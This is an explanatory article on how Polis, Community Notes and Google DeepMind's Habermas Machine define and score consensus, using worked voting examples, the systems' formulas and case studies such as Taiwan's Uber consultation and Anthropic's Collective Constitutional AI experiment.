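# How Polis, Community Notes and AI mediators define the consensus they are judged by

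## Group statements, scoring rules and measures of success

Polis, Community Notes and the Habermas Machine are computer systems for finding a text that people on different sides of a dispute can accept. A text offered as acceptable to a whole group, or to most people in each part of it, is a group statement. It may be a one-line opinion on taxi regulation, a correction under a social media post, or a paragraph on whether to lower the voting age. All three systems collect or write far more candidate texts than anyone can use, so each needs a scoring rule, which is a formula or model that ranks the candidates. The designer of a scoring rule has to decide what counts as agreement.

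Polis is an open-source web application, first developed in 2012, for putting an open question to a large number of people. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time, but they cannot reply to each other. In Taiwan, facilitators used Polis to ask the public, including taxi and Uber drivers, how the country should regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements, according to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*. Polis clusters participants who voted alike into opinion groups. To show what the groups share, it can rank statements by group-informed consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree.

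Community Notes attaches short explanations to posts on X, formerly Twitter, that may mislead readers. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write the notes and rate each other's, and a note appears publicly under a post only if it reaches Helpful status. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues give two reasons for not just adding up the votes. Anyone can download the ratings and the code, which would make a plain count easy to manipulate, and the team wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. They chose a "bridging" rule, which favours notes that win approval from raters who usually disagree. Most notes never reach Helpful status, and DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that some 88% sit at "Needs More Ratings". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and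 AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since taken up similar schemes. Meta's *Community Notes* page gives much the same condition for publishing a note as X does.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes the group statement itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. The machine drafts statements for the group, the members rank them and criticise the winner, and the machine drafts again.

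The Habermas Machine uses two kinds of model. A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which also lets it write new passages. A reward model gives a numerical estimate of how much a person would like a text, and is trained on examples of people's ratings or rankings. The language model can keep producing drafts, but five people can read only a few in an hour. A personalised reward model therefore predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election on those predictions to decide which draft to show.

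### Four words for agreement

People who write about these systems use terms from democratic theory, often loosely. Deliberation means that people consider their own and other people's reasons before they make up their minds. Voting is not deliberation, though it may follow it. The three systems offer fairly limited forms of deliberation. A Polis participant reads opinions but cannot answer them, and members of a Habermas Machine group see each other's views only as the machine has combined them. When Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to mirror the UK population, they left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include.

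Majority support means that more than half of the group is in favour. Consensus in the strict sense means that everyone agrees, which none of the three systems requires. They look for a weaker form of agreement, broad support from more than one camp. A compromise is an option that each side can live with, although it may be neither side's first choice.

Endorsement measures how strongly a participant says they agree with a group statement. Participants may endorse a statement because they share its view or, as Tessler and colleagues point out, because it seems the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", even though they still hold a different view. The scale records both kinds of approval in the same way, so a vote in favour does not show which one a participant had in mind.

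### Score, success and value

The scoring rule determines which text wins, while the success measure is the figure people report as evidence that the system worked. Both are proxies for the reason people want such a system, which might be that the result is fair, that people end up better informed, or that those who lose still regard the outcome as legitimate. Nobody can compute this wider value directly. The same proxy may serve as both the scoring rule and the success measure.

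The difference between a scoring rule and a measure of success is easiest to see in Community Notes. X gives the wider aim as "a better informed world", while the scoring rule works on contributors' ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) sets two goals for notes, that they improve readers' understanding and that a broad range of people find them helpful. The Birdwatch team surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors, showing some of them a post alone and others the post with a note. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw a note that the algorithm had picked were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and 64% of users found such notes helpful.

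This is much stronger evidence than the score itself, because the answers came from other people and one of the questions was different. But it still doesn't measure truth. Wojcik and colleagues count a note as informing understanding if readers who see it agree less with a "potentially misleading" post. A persuasive but mistaken note on an accurate post would also pass that test.

Success measures can also end up being used to select what they are meant to judge. The team had used an earlier survey, in December 2021, to help choose among candidate algorithms. In that survey, the effect was 41% for the winning type of algorithm and 22% for notes chosen by the pilot's original rule, a simple 84% supermajority. The fall from 41% to 26% in the next survey, in April, is roughly what one would expect if the winner's first result was partly luck. It doesn't prove that, because the April survey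 used different posts and included notes that scored too low for public display. The April figure is safer to quote because the team had already chosen the algorithm by then.

A scoring rule can fail to serve a wider goal in individual cases. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers presented routine changes in the Associated Press's vote count as evidence of rigging against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegation. Both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none cleared the rating process, as DiResta (2026) recounts in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. If the goal is to show readers sound corrections, the rule failed here. But Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, argues in the 2024 interview that a correct note which one side regards as biased may inform nobody and may reduce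 trust in the whole system. The disagreement is partly factual, about whether people learn from corrections they dislike, and partly about whether an accurate public record is worth having even when they don't.

The Habermas Machine's score and headline result are much closer in what they measure. Its designers trained it to produce statements that group members would endorse, and the headline result is that group members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These preferences came from real participants rather than the reward model, but they still measure what the training was meant to raise. Some of the other measures are less closely tied to the training goal. A separate panel of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but found no statistical difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or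 included the minority view.

Tessler and colleagues nonetheless call the method fair, partly because every participant's predicted vote has equal weight in the simulated election, and partly because their analysis of the texts found that revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. Both are reasonable senses of "fair", but the panel was asked about a different one. The machine was also never meant to produce an informed result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a system card (a short description of what a tool does and doesn't do) which states that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

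Polis's developers hope for legislation that better represents the collective will. As part of their evidence from the Uber consultation, Small and colleagues report that many statements drew broad support from people on both sides, which is very nearly what the score rewards. They also say that Polis has directly affected legislation. That would be a different sort of success, and checking it requires evidence from outside the voting data.

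### A town votes on its high street

The choice of scoring rule can change which statement wins. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Palomo Hernández as arguing that what a system optimises and how it combines people's views already contain an idea of what deliberation should accomplish.

Suppose a town of 100 people is arguing about cars on its high street. A camp of 70 mostly wants the cars gone, and a camp of 30 mostly wants them to stay. Everyone votes for or against each of three statements.

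| Statement | Votes in the camp of 70 | Votes in the camp of 30 | Whole town | Support in the less favourable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the high street to cars permanently | 68 (97%) | 6 (20%) | 74 | 20% |
| B: Try Sunday closures for six months and publish the results | 48 (69%) | 21 (70%) | 69 | 69% |
| C: The council should listen to residents | 66 (94%) | 29 (97%) | 95 | 94% |

Counting votes across the whole town puts A ahead of B by 74 to 69. Scoring each statement by its support in whichever camp likes it less puts B ahead by 69% to 20%. (B's support is slightly lower in the large camp.) The votes are the same under both rules, so the choice between the rules depends on what the vote is for. A supporter of the first rule can say that five more people want A, and that a minority of 30 should not be able to block what 74 people support. A supporter of the second can say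 that A leaves four-fifths of the smaller camp on the losing side of a permanent change, and that a statement one camp rejects hardly represents the group.

If C is included again, it easily wins under both rules, and it would be the only one of the three to clear Birdwatch's old 84% bar. But it has so little content that a resident who wants every car gone and a resident who wants more parking can both vote for it, and the council could adopt it without changing anything it does.

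Adjusting how much weight each camp gets won't put B ahead of C. C has more votes than B in both camps, so any rule that uses only these votes and treats more support as better will rank C above B. To justify choosing B, the town has to consider something other than the votes, such as whether the statement proposes an action or whether people will know more in six months.

Real consultations need not end in C. One widely supported statement in the Uber consultation would require drivers to carry liability insurance, which is definite enough to put into law. But small changes of wording mattered a great deal. Members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", yet did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. A high score for the milder version could mean that it expressed a real point of agreement the insult had obscured, or that it committed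 people to less.

Suppose, finally, that the council adopts the second rule, publishes C, and announces that the statement has 94% support even in the camp that likes it less. The announcement is accurate, but C won because of that figure, so anyone who knew the rule could have guessed before the vote that the winner would have a similar one. How much the announcement adds therefore depends on what else the council knows. The same is true when a Helpful note, a Polis consensus statement or a paragraph from the Habermas Machine is reported to score well by the rule that selected it.

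## Polis: agreement across opinion groups

The town in the example had two camps that everyone could name. Organisers of a real consultation often don't know how many camps there are or who belongs to them, so Polis infers the camps from the votes. A statement's score therefore depends on how Polis groups the participants as well as on the votes on that statement.

### From votes to groups

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a question and usually a few seed statements, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters, and moderators can remove them. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) shows that Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders, has explained in two ways why participants can't reply to each other. In 2016 he stressed that doing away with replies "gets you a matrix", which machines are good at analysing. In 2022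 he said that most people on social media read without writing, and that voting takes them much less effort.

Polis records votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is +1, a disagree vote −1 and a pass 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a number that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

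With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Polis reduces these to two using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. People who voted alike land near each other on the map. People who have voted on few statements would land near the middle, because Polis fills in their missing votes with averages, so the software moves them outwards. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without this adjustment.

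In the Uber conversation, the map left out more than 70% of the variation in the votes. Its first direction, which ran roughly from opponents of Uber to supporters, accounted for 22%, and its second for 6.2%. Some of the rest is presumably noise, but some could be real disagreement about a third subject.

Polis then uses k-means clustering to find groups on the map. K-means places K centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. K, the number of groups, must be set beforehand, so Polis tries every number from two to five and keeps the grouping with the highest silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants are close to their own group and far from the others. Because the search starts at two, Polis never reports a single group, even when participants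 form one continuous spread.

To show what a group stands for, Polis picks out representative statements, which are those on which the group's members vote differently from everyone else. In the town, the estimated chance of agreeing with A is 4.4 times as high in the camp of 70 as in the camp of 30, so A is representative of the large camp. For C the ratio is 0.99, so C doesn't distinguish the two camps. Polis also weights the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a few votes don't put a statement at the top of the list. The software doesn't analyze the text of the statements, so a label such as "pro-Uber" is always a person's interpretation.

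The votes also affect which statements people see next. Polis draws each one at random, with odds proportional to

$$\left[P_{agree}\,(1-P_{pass})\,(1+E)\,(1+2^{3-N/5})\right]^2$$

$P_{agree}$ and $P_{pass}$ are the estimated shares of all voters who agreed or passed, and $N$ is the number of votes so far. $E$ is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. It favours statements that divide people, because these help to place voters on the map. The last factor gives new statements a chance, since it is 9 for a brand-new statement, 2 after 15 votes and close to 1 after 50.

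$P_{agree}$ favours popular statements, and the square makes this a strong preference. Other things being equal, a statement with twice the agreement comes up four times as often. Participants therefore see a selection that leans towards what others have already liked, which could make the group look more united to its members than the full list would. (The Uber conversation took place before Polis had this feature.)

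### Group-informed consensus

For each opinion group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{agree votes}+1}{\text{votes}+2}$$

*Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes the same calculation as Small and colleagues, who call the result "group-aware consensus". The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when a group hasn't voted yet, and they prevent two or three votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 1. A pass adds to the total but not to the agree votes, so it lowers a score by the same amount as a disagree vote.

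Groups count equally whatever their size. The developers want any group united against a statement, even a small one, to be able to keep it from scoring well. This power is weaker than a veto, because strong support in one group can make up for lukewarm support in another. Without the added 1 and 2, a statement that wins everyone in one group and half of the other scores 0.50, slightly more than one that wins 70% of both (0.49).

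Scores also fall as the number of groups grows. Support of 90% in every group gives a score of 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so a score means little without the number of groups.

With the town's camps of 70 and 30 as the two groups, C comes first, B second and A a distant third. But suppose the camp of 70 is really two groups. Fifty people want fewer cars and will accept partial measures, while 20 want the cars gone and see a six-month trial as a way to delay that. Of the 50, 49 agree with A and 46 with B. Of the 20, 19 agree with A but only 2 with B. The totals across all 70 are still 68 for A and 48 for B.

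| Statement | Two groups (70, 30) | Three groups (50, 20, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street permanently | 69/72 × 7/32 = 0.21 | 50/52 × 20/22 × 7/32 = 0.19 |
| B: Try Sunday closures | 49/72 × 22/32 = 0.47 | 47/52 × 3/22 × 22/32 = 0.08 |
| C: Listen to residents | 67/72 × 30/32 = 0.87 | 0.71 to 0.81, depending on where its four opponents in the old camp fall |

A now beats B, though nobody has changed a vote. With two groups, the 18 of these 20 people who rejected B belonged to a group that favoured it by 48 to 22. When the 20 form their own group, their votes cut B's score by more than four-fifths.

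The developers acknowledge that the score "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like". The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* adds that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that k-means is a simple, old method that the developers value because it is predictable and easy to interpret. Polis chooses the number of groups using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how clearly the groups separate on the map. But whether 20 impatient residents should count as their own group is a political question that has little to do with that separation. The map uses every vote on every statement, so votes on a dozen new statements about cycle lanes could also redraw the groups and change B's score without any new votes on B.

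Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, followed the groups in the Uber conversation day by day. There were four on 15 July 2015, the first official day of voting, three on the 16th and two on the 17th, and there were still two when the exercise ended in August. Some movement is natural when few people have voted. But even at the end, Moats and Tseng see a single spectrum with two poles in the developers' own plot of the participants, where the software had drawn a boundary. (Their own network diagrams show many links across that boundary. They drew them from agree votes alone, however, and acknowledge that this may hide some of the division.)

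Moats and Tseng showed that the grouping was unstable, but they did not recalculate any statement's score with a different number of groups, so how much the ranking would have changed is unknown. An organiser could check this fairly easily by scoring every statement with two, three, four and five groups and seeing which statements stay near the top. In the town, C stays near the top with three groups, but B does not.

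### What people write for Polis

Polis's format discourages argument. Moderators enforce a rule of one claim per statement, because a vote on two claims at once is hard to interpret. On the second day of the Uber conversation, several participants wrote that the ministry had already ordered Uber to stop or that the company was breaking existing rules, and demanded to know why it was still operating. A moderator deleted these statements, possibly because they were too long. Moats and Tseng think the moderator also supplied a shorter version, which said that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not need to give their opinions. By the end, the shorter version had more disagree votes than any other statement. People had voted on the conclusion without seeing the reasons for it, though the originals might have done just as badly.

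Participants did find ways to answer each other. Moats and Tseng describe a wave of statements praising Uber, then one criticizing its prices, then more praise, in an order that looks like a conversation.

A more ambitious claim is that Polis leads people to write comments that appeal to the other side. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that people "naturally try to draft comments that will win votes from both sides". *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* likewise credits the display of each group's reactions with encouraging broader statements. Its example is a call for the government to use the dispute to raise taxis to Uber's standard of service, which won 95% agreement across all groups. The call appealed to both sides because Uber's admirers could read it as praise and taxi drivers could read it as a promise of help.

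But a statement's popularity doesn't show that the display made its author write it that way. Showing that would require running the same consultation with and without the map and comparing what people wrote. Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had examined how the display settings affect behaviour. Moats and Tseng suspect that the map may also have the opposite effect, hardening the two sides it depicts. In their data, the software settled on two groups slightly before statements became more plainly for or against Uber, but they say this cannot establish cause and effect.

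Single claims also cause a problem when someone has to use the results, because Polis scores each statement separately and doesn't measure support for the list as a whole. If 80% of people support one statement and 80% support another, as few as 60% may support both. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, stopped using Polis after one trial. He told Connor that the statements it had identified as consensus weren't really connected to each other, and that "consensus" was the wrong word for them.

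### Uber in Taiwan

The Uber consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process in which Taiwanese officials and civic technologists used Polis to prepare public meetings on new regulations. Moderation left 98 statements, and 1,238 participants had cast enough votes to be included. Shareable reports that the points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015.

Only proposals with at least 80% agreement among everyone in the discussion went onto the agenda. Audrey Tang, who facilitated the process and later became Taiwan's digital minister, confirmed this to Rashbrooke in *Questions about Uber*. She explained that, with two groups, the rule of thumb was agreement from all of the majority group and half of the minority group.

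That sum comes to 80% only if the groups are 60% and 40% of the participants. If the majority group were 80% of the participants, a proposal could reach the threshold without any votes from the other group. We therefore need each group's votes to know whether an overall figure of 80% reflects agreement across groups. Small and colleagues publish those votes for the most popular statements, which show support in both groups.

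People who describe vTaiwan as a success mostly point to what the government did afterwards. Moats and Tseng write that the Ministry of Transportation revised several clauses of its regulations as a result. Harvard's *vTaiwan* reports that the programme had run 26 times by August 2018 and led to government action in 80% of cases. Government action is better evidence than another vote count, because a ministry can ignore a high score. But Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, explains that the government had agreed beforehand to act on the consensus points or say why it could not. Its action therefore shows that officials largely kept a promise, but is weaker evidence that the policies were good or that the losing side accepted them.

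Taxi drivers kept protesting. Tang said this was partly because taxi associations from other cities, where UberX had not yet started when the consultation began, did not take part. No score could have reflected their objections because they did not vote. Rashbrooke also suggested that the recommendations let Uber keep denying that it employed its drivers. Tang replied that participants still saw employment status as a flexible concept.

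### Anthropic's list of principles

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to draft principles for a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. A sample of 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. Moderators cut these to 275, and Polis found two opinion groups among the participants.

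This time Huang and colleagues did use group-informed consensus to decide which statements counted. Anthropic's existing list of principles contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they too had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They admit that there was no true reference point, and chose this one to make the two lists comparable. With equal support in both groups, a score of 0.723 means about 85% agreement in each. The cut-off was only slightly above the median score of 0.70, but a proposal that barely met Tang's rule of thumb, with a score of about 0.50, would have fallen well short.

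Before training the model on the statements, the researchers merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". They tried to change as little as possible, but the scores come from votes on the original wording.

Huang and colleagues reported several signs of success, including low polarisation. The median was 0.25 on an index that runs from 0, when everybody votes the same way, to 1, when agree and disagree votes are equal. The index is useful for describing the public's opinions, but it is calculated from the same votes as the score.

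They also trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and one with Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. Nobody had selected statements for their effect on those tests, so the result is independent of the score. To learn whether the score was a good way to choose statements, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on statements picked from the same 275 by some other rule.

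However, the public's model matched Americans' survey answers slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

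### Summaries by language models

Connor writes in 2026 that Polis does not currently use large language models, though its developers have been experimenting with them. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), a joint paper from the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic, reports pilot experiments with Claude on tasks such as moderating and summarising, and describes the summaries as very promising. But a summary is a new text, so votes on the original statements don't count as votes on it. The researchers' solution was to have Claude turn its summaries into short statements "likely to get consensus", which participants could vote on like any others after being told that some were machine-generated.

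They tried this on data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude wrote six statements, including that better urban planning would benefit everyone and that differences make a community stronger. Connor compares them with the ten residents' statements that had the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. Residents wanted better traffic flow on Scottsville Road and more competition among internet providers, and they agreed by 509 votes to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it. A council could meet or refuse these demands. Connor's ranking uses votes from the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the statements did in each opinion group. The researchers could not put Claude's six statements to the residents, so nobody knows how they would have scored.

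## Community Notes: helpfulness to raters who usually disagree

Polis sorts participants into groups and then compares the groups' votes. Community Notes instead places each rater along a line, based on how that person has rated notes in the past, and favours notes that raters at both ends approve of. Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the rule, consider this an advantage over Polis because it avoids the assumptions involved in dividing people into distinct clusters. But the rule still assumes that a single line is enough to describe how raters disagree.

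### How a note reaches a post

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) describes how people join. An X user needs an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. New members begin by rating notes, and X lets them write their own once it considers their ratings reliable. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people still do the rating.

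Contributors see a proposed note beneath the post and rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Several notes may compete on the same post, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports one post that attracted 90. Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and can move to Helpful or Not Helpful. Even contributors have to click to read a note with Not Helpful status.

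A note needs at least five ratings to get a verdict, and Miller and colleagues say that in practice it needs about ten to become Helpful. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. Too few people had rated these notes to show whether raters would have agreed on them. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful.

### The parts of a rating

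The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ by adding four numbers:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The global mean, $\mu$, reflects how favourable ratings are overall. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is higher for people who tend to rate notes favourably. The rater factor, $f_u$, and the note factor, $f_n$, are positions on the line of disagreement. The model predicts a better rating when the two factors have the same sign, because their product is then positive, and a worse one when their signs differ.

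The remaining term, the note intercept $i_n$, is the note's estimated helpfulness after the model has allowed for generous raters and shared viewpoints. Film recommendation systems use the same kind of model to predict what each customer will like, but Community Notes ignores the personal predictions and uses the note intercept to decide which notes everyone sees.

Nobody tells the software where a rater or a note belongs. It chooses all the numbers together, so as to make this total as small as possible:

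$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\left(\mu^2+\sum i_u^2+\sum i_n^2\right) + 0.03\left(\sum f_u^2+\sum f_n^2\right)$$

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other terms penalize large values, which keeps a few ratings from producing extreme estimates. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors.

Wojcik and colleagues gave a note Helpful status if its intercept was at least 0.40, and Not Helpful status if it was −0.08 or lower. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties and thresholds to reconstruct X's main model.

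### Two notes worked by hand

Suppose that the global mean is 0.2, that all rater intercepts are 0, and that every rater has a factor of either +0.8 or −0.8. Leave out the penalties for now. Eight raters on the plus side give note X a 1, and two on the minus side give it a 0. The model fits these ratings exactly if

$$0.2 + i_n + 0.8f_n = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 + i_n - 0.8f_n = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives $i_n = 0.3$, and subtracting them gives $f_n = 0.625$. Note Y averages 0.7 on both sides, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

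| Note | Average on the plus side | Average on the minus side | Average of all ratings | Note factor | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (eight raters) | 0 (two raters) | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |

Note X has the higher average rating but stays hidden. More supporters from the same side wouldn't help, because 800 of them would raise its average to almost 1 but leave its intercept at 0.3.

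In this simplified case, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.2. A note therefore needs a midpoint of at least 0.6, which it can reach by averaging 0.6 on both sides, or 1 on one side and 0.2 on the other. Polis's score, which multiplies the groups' support, would be higher for the first note (0.36 against 0.20). X has since added a check that the note factor is smaller than 0.5 in either direction. The second note has a factor of exactly 0.5, so it fails, but one that averages 0.95 and 0.25 passes.

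The penalties matter most when one side hasn't rated the note at all. If ten raters on the plus side give a note a 1, the note could be good, or it could be one that their side likes. Without penalties, both explanations fit the ratings equally well. With the actual penalties and the same rater factors, the intercept is 0.19 and the note stays hidden. If the penalty on intercepts were as low as the one on factors, the intercept would be 0.49 and X would publish the note. Wojcik and colleagues made the intercept penalty higher because they thought it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one.

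The penalties also pull a rater's factor towards zero when that person has rated few notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model therefore treats newcomers as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate their factors. This is a sensible default, but neutral raters have a lot of influence on the note intercept. Ten raters with a factor of zero who all gave a note a 1 would raise its intercept to 0.79, even if they all belonged to the same party.

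### Filters and later additions

The original Community Notes algorithm ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings. It ran the model once to give every note a provisional verdict, then ran it again with only the raters whose early ratings had matched those verdicts at least 66% of the time. This filter, together with one on people who had written poorly rated notes, removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

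The filter reduces the influence of careless or malicious raters on the second run. But it cannot distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who often disagrees with the provisional verdict, and it gives people a reason to guess that verdict when they rate.

X has added many more steps since. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which introduces a research dataset, lists the main ones. The software adds invented ratings to see how far a note's intercept might still move. It also returns a note to Needs More Ratings unless it finds two reasons that raters commonly gave for their verdict. A note's verdict normally becomes fixed after two weeks.

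The threshold for Not Helpful now also depends on the note factor. The intercept must fall below −0.05 − 0.8 × |$f_n$|, which for note X is −0.55 instead of the original −0.08. So a note that strongly divides raters is more likely to stay undecided than to be marked unhelpful.

X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public guide to the algorithm, describes separate runs of the model on different sets of ratings. The Core model covers places where the programme is well established, the Expansion model covers newer countries, and Topic models cover particular subjects. The guide also describes a rough check on accuracy. If more raters mark a note "Incorrect" than the model would predict from them, the note needs a higher score to become Helpful or cannot become Helpful at all.

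Another rule uses the two sides' average ratings directly. A note becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less.

X also waits at least 30 minutes before showing a newly Helpful note, and up to three hours if another model predicts that the note will lose that status. This reduces the number of notes that appear only briefly. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine note scores in November 2025, following criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

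Outsiders can check most of this with the code and data that X publishes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) ran the code and obtained the same verdict as X on 99.8% of notes.

### What "usually disagree" means

Community Notes treats two people as usually disagreeing if its model has placed them far apart, which happens only if they have rated notes differently in the past. The model uses no information about anyone's politics, although people often describe Community Notes as requiring agreement between left and right. If a socialist and a conservative like and dislike the same notes, they sit close together on the line, and a note gains little from pleasing both.

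The ratings therefore determine both which disagreement a note has to bridge and whether it has bridged it. A dispute that the line doesn't capture cannot count as a divide, however important it is to the people involved.

Good evidence suggests that the line between raters who usually disagree roughly follows party politics. In the December 2021 survey, Democrats rated notes chosen by this type of algorithm about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. Wojcik and colleagues asked respondents for their party, so the result doesn't depend on how the model defines disagreement. But the match is far from complete. In the April 2022 survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the algorithm's notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

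Wojcik and colleagues chose a single dimension partly because they had only 7,088 usable notes. Adding a second dimension reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add more dimensions as the programme grew.

### A second line of disagreement

By June 2026, X had far more ratings but still used only one dimension in every version of the model. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model with two dimensions and kept the original penalties. They used 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people had given to 2.33 million notes.

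A model that places raters on one line could miss a disagreement that doesn't follow that line. Suppose a vaccine note cites a public health agency. On each side of the political line, half of the raters trust the agency and give the note a 1, and half distrust it and give the note a 0. Both sides average 0.5, so the model gives the note a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.3. These are the same numbers it would give a note that everyone found mediocre, even though this note split its raters as sharply as note X did.

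A second line would record the split without raising the intercept, and in some cases it would make publication harder. If 80% of raters on each political side trusted the agency, the model with one line would give the note an intercept of 0.6, which is high enough for publication. If the model also placed raters at +0.8 or −0.8 for trust, the intercept would be 0.3.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a second line exists in the real data by hiding 2% of the ratings and measuring how well the model predicted them. X had by then replaced its public data with a smaller release, so the full comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July 2026.

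| Lines of disagreement in the model | Prediction error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second line reduces the error by 6%, and the third barely reduces it further. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a model with two lines predicted no better than one with none, but its second line still accounted for half of the variation in note factors. The evidence for a real divide is therefore the improvement in prediction rather than the second line's share of the variation.

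They also tested whether the second line merely reflected which subjects people had rated. They removed all notes about COVID and Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from eight other subjects, and used those positions to predict ratings of the removed notes. The second line improved these predictions more than the political line did, so a rater's position on it evidently reflects something that carries over from one subject to another.

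It is less certain what the second line measures. Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, while notes on immigration lie near its middle, although they divide raters politically more than any other subject. Andreou and Sirivianos read the line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. This is plausible, but they had no direct measure of trust, and they acknowledge that part of the line may reflect region or language. When they left out COVID and Ukraine, the second line that emerged correlated only weakly with the one in the full data.

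If they are right, a COVID note has to get past two separate disagreements. In the interview Baxter and colleagues gave in 2024, Coleman recalled COVID as an early polarising topic on which "the product had to prove itself". X has published 9.0% of the COVID notes in the study, compared with 27.2% of those about scams and fraud.

Among notes that barely divide raters politically, X published far fewer of those far from the middle of the trust line. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the 20% that were least divisive on the political line, and sorted them by distance from the middle of the trust line. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Notes far from the middle attract fewer ratings, so the 100-rating minimum makes the comparison fairer. Without it, the figures are 45.8% and 2.7%.

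The low-publication notes had low intercepts whether the model had one line or two, so adding the second would not get them published under the current rule. The results therefore do not show that X is hiding many good notes by using one line. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of these notes may be less helpful on their merits, but they did not check the notes' accuracy, so they cannot say how many.

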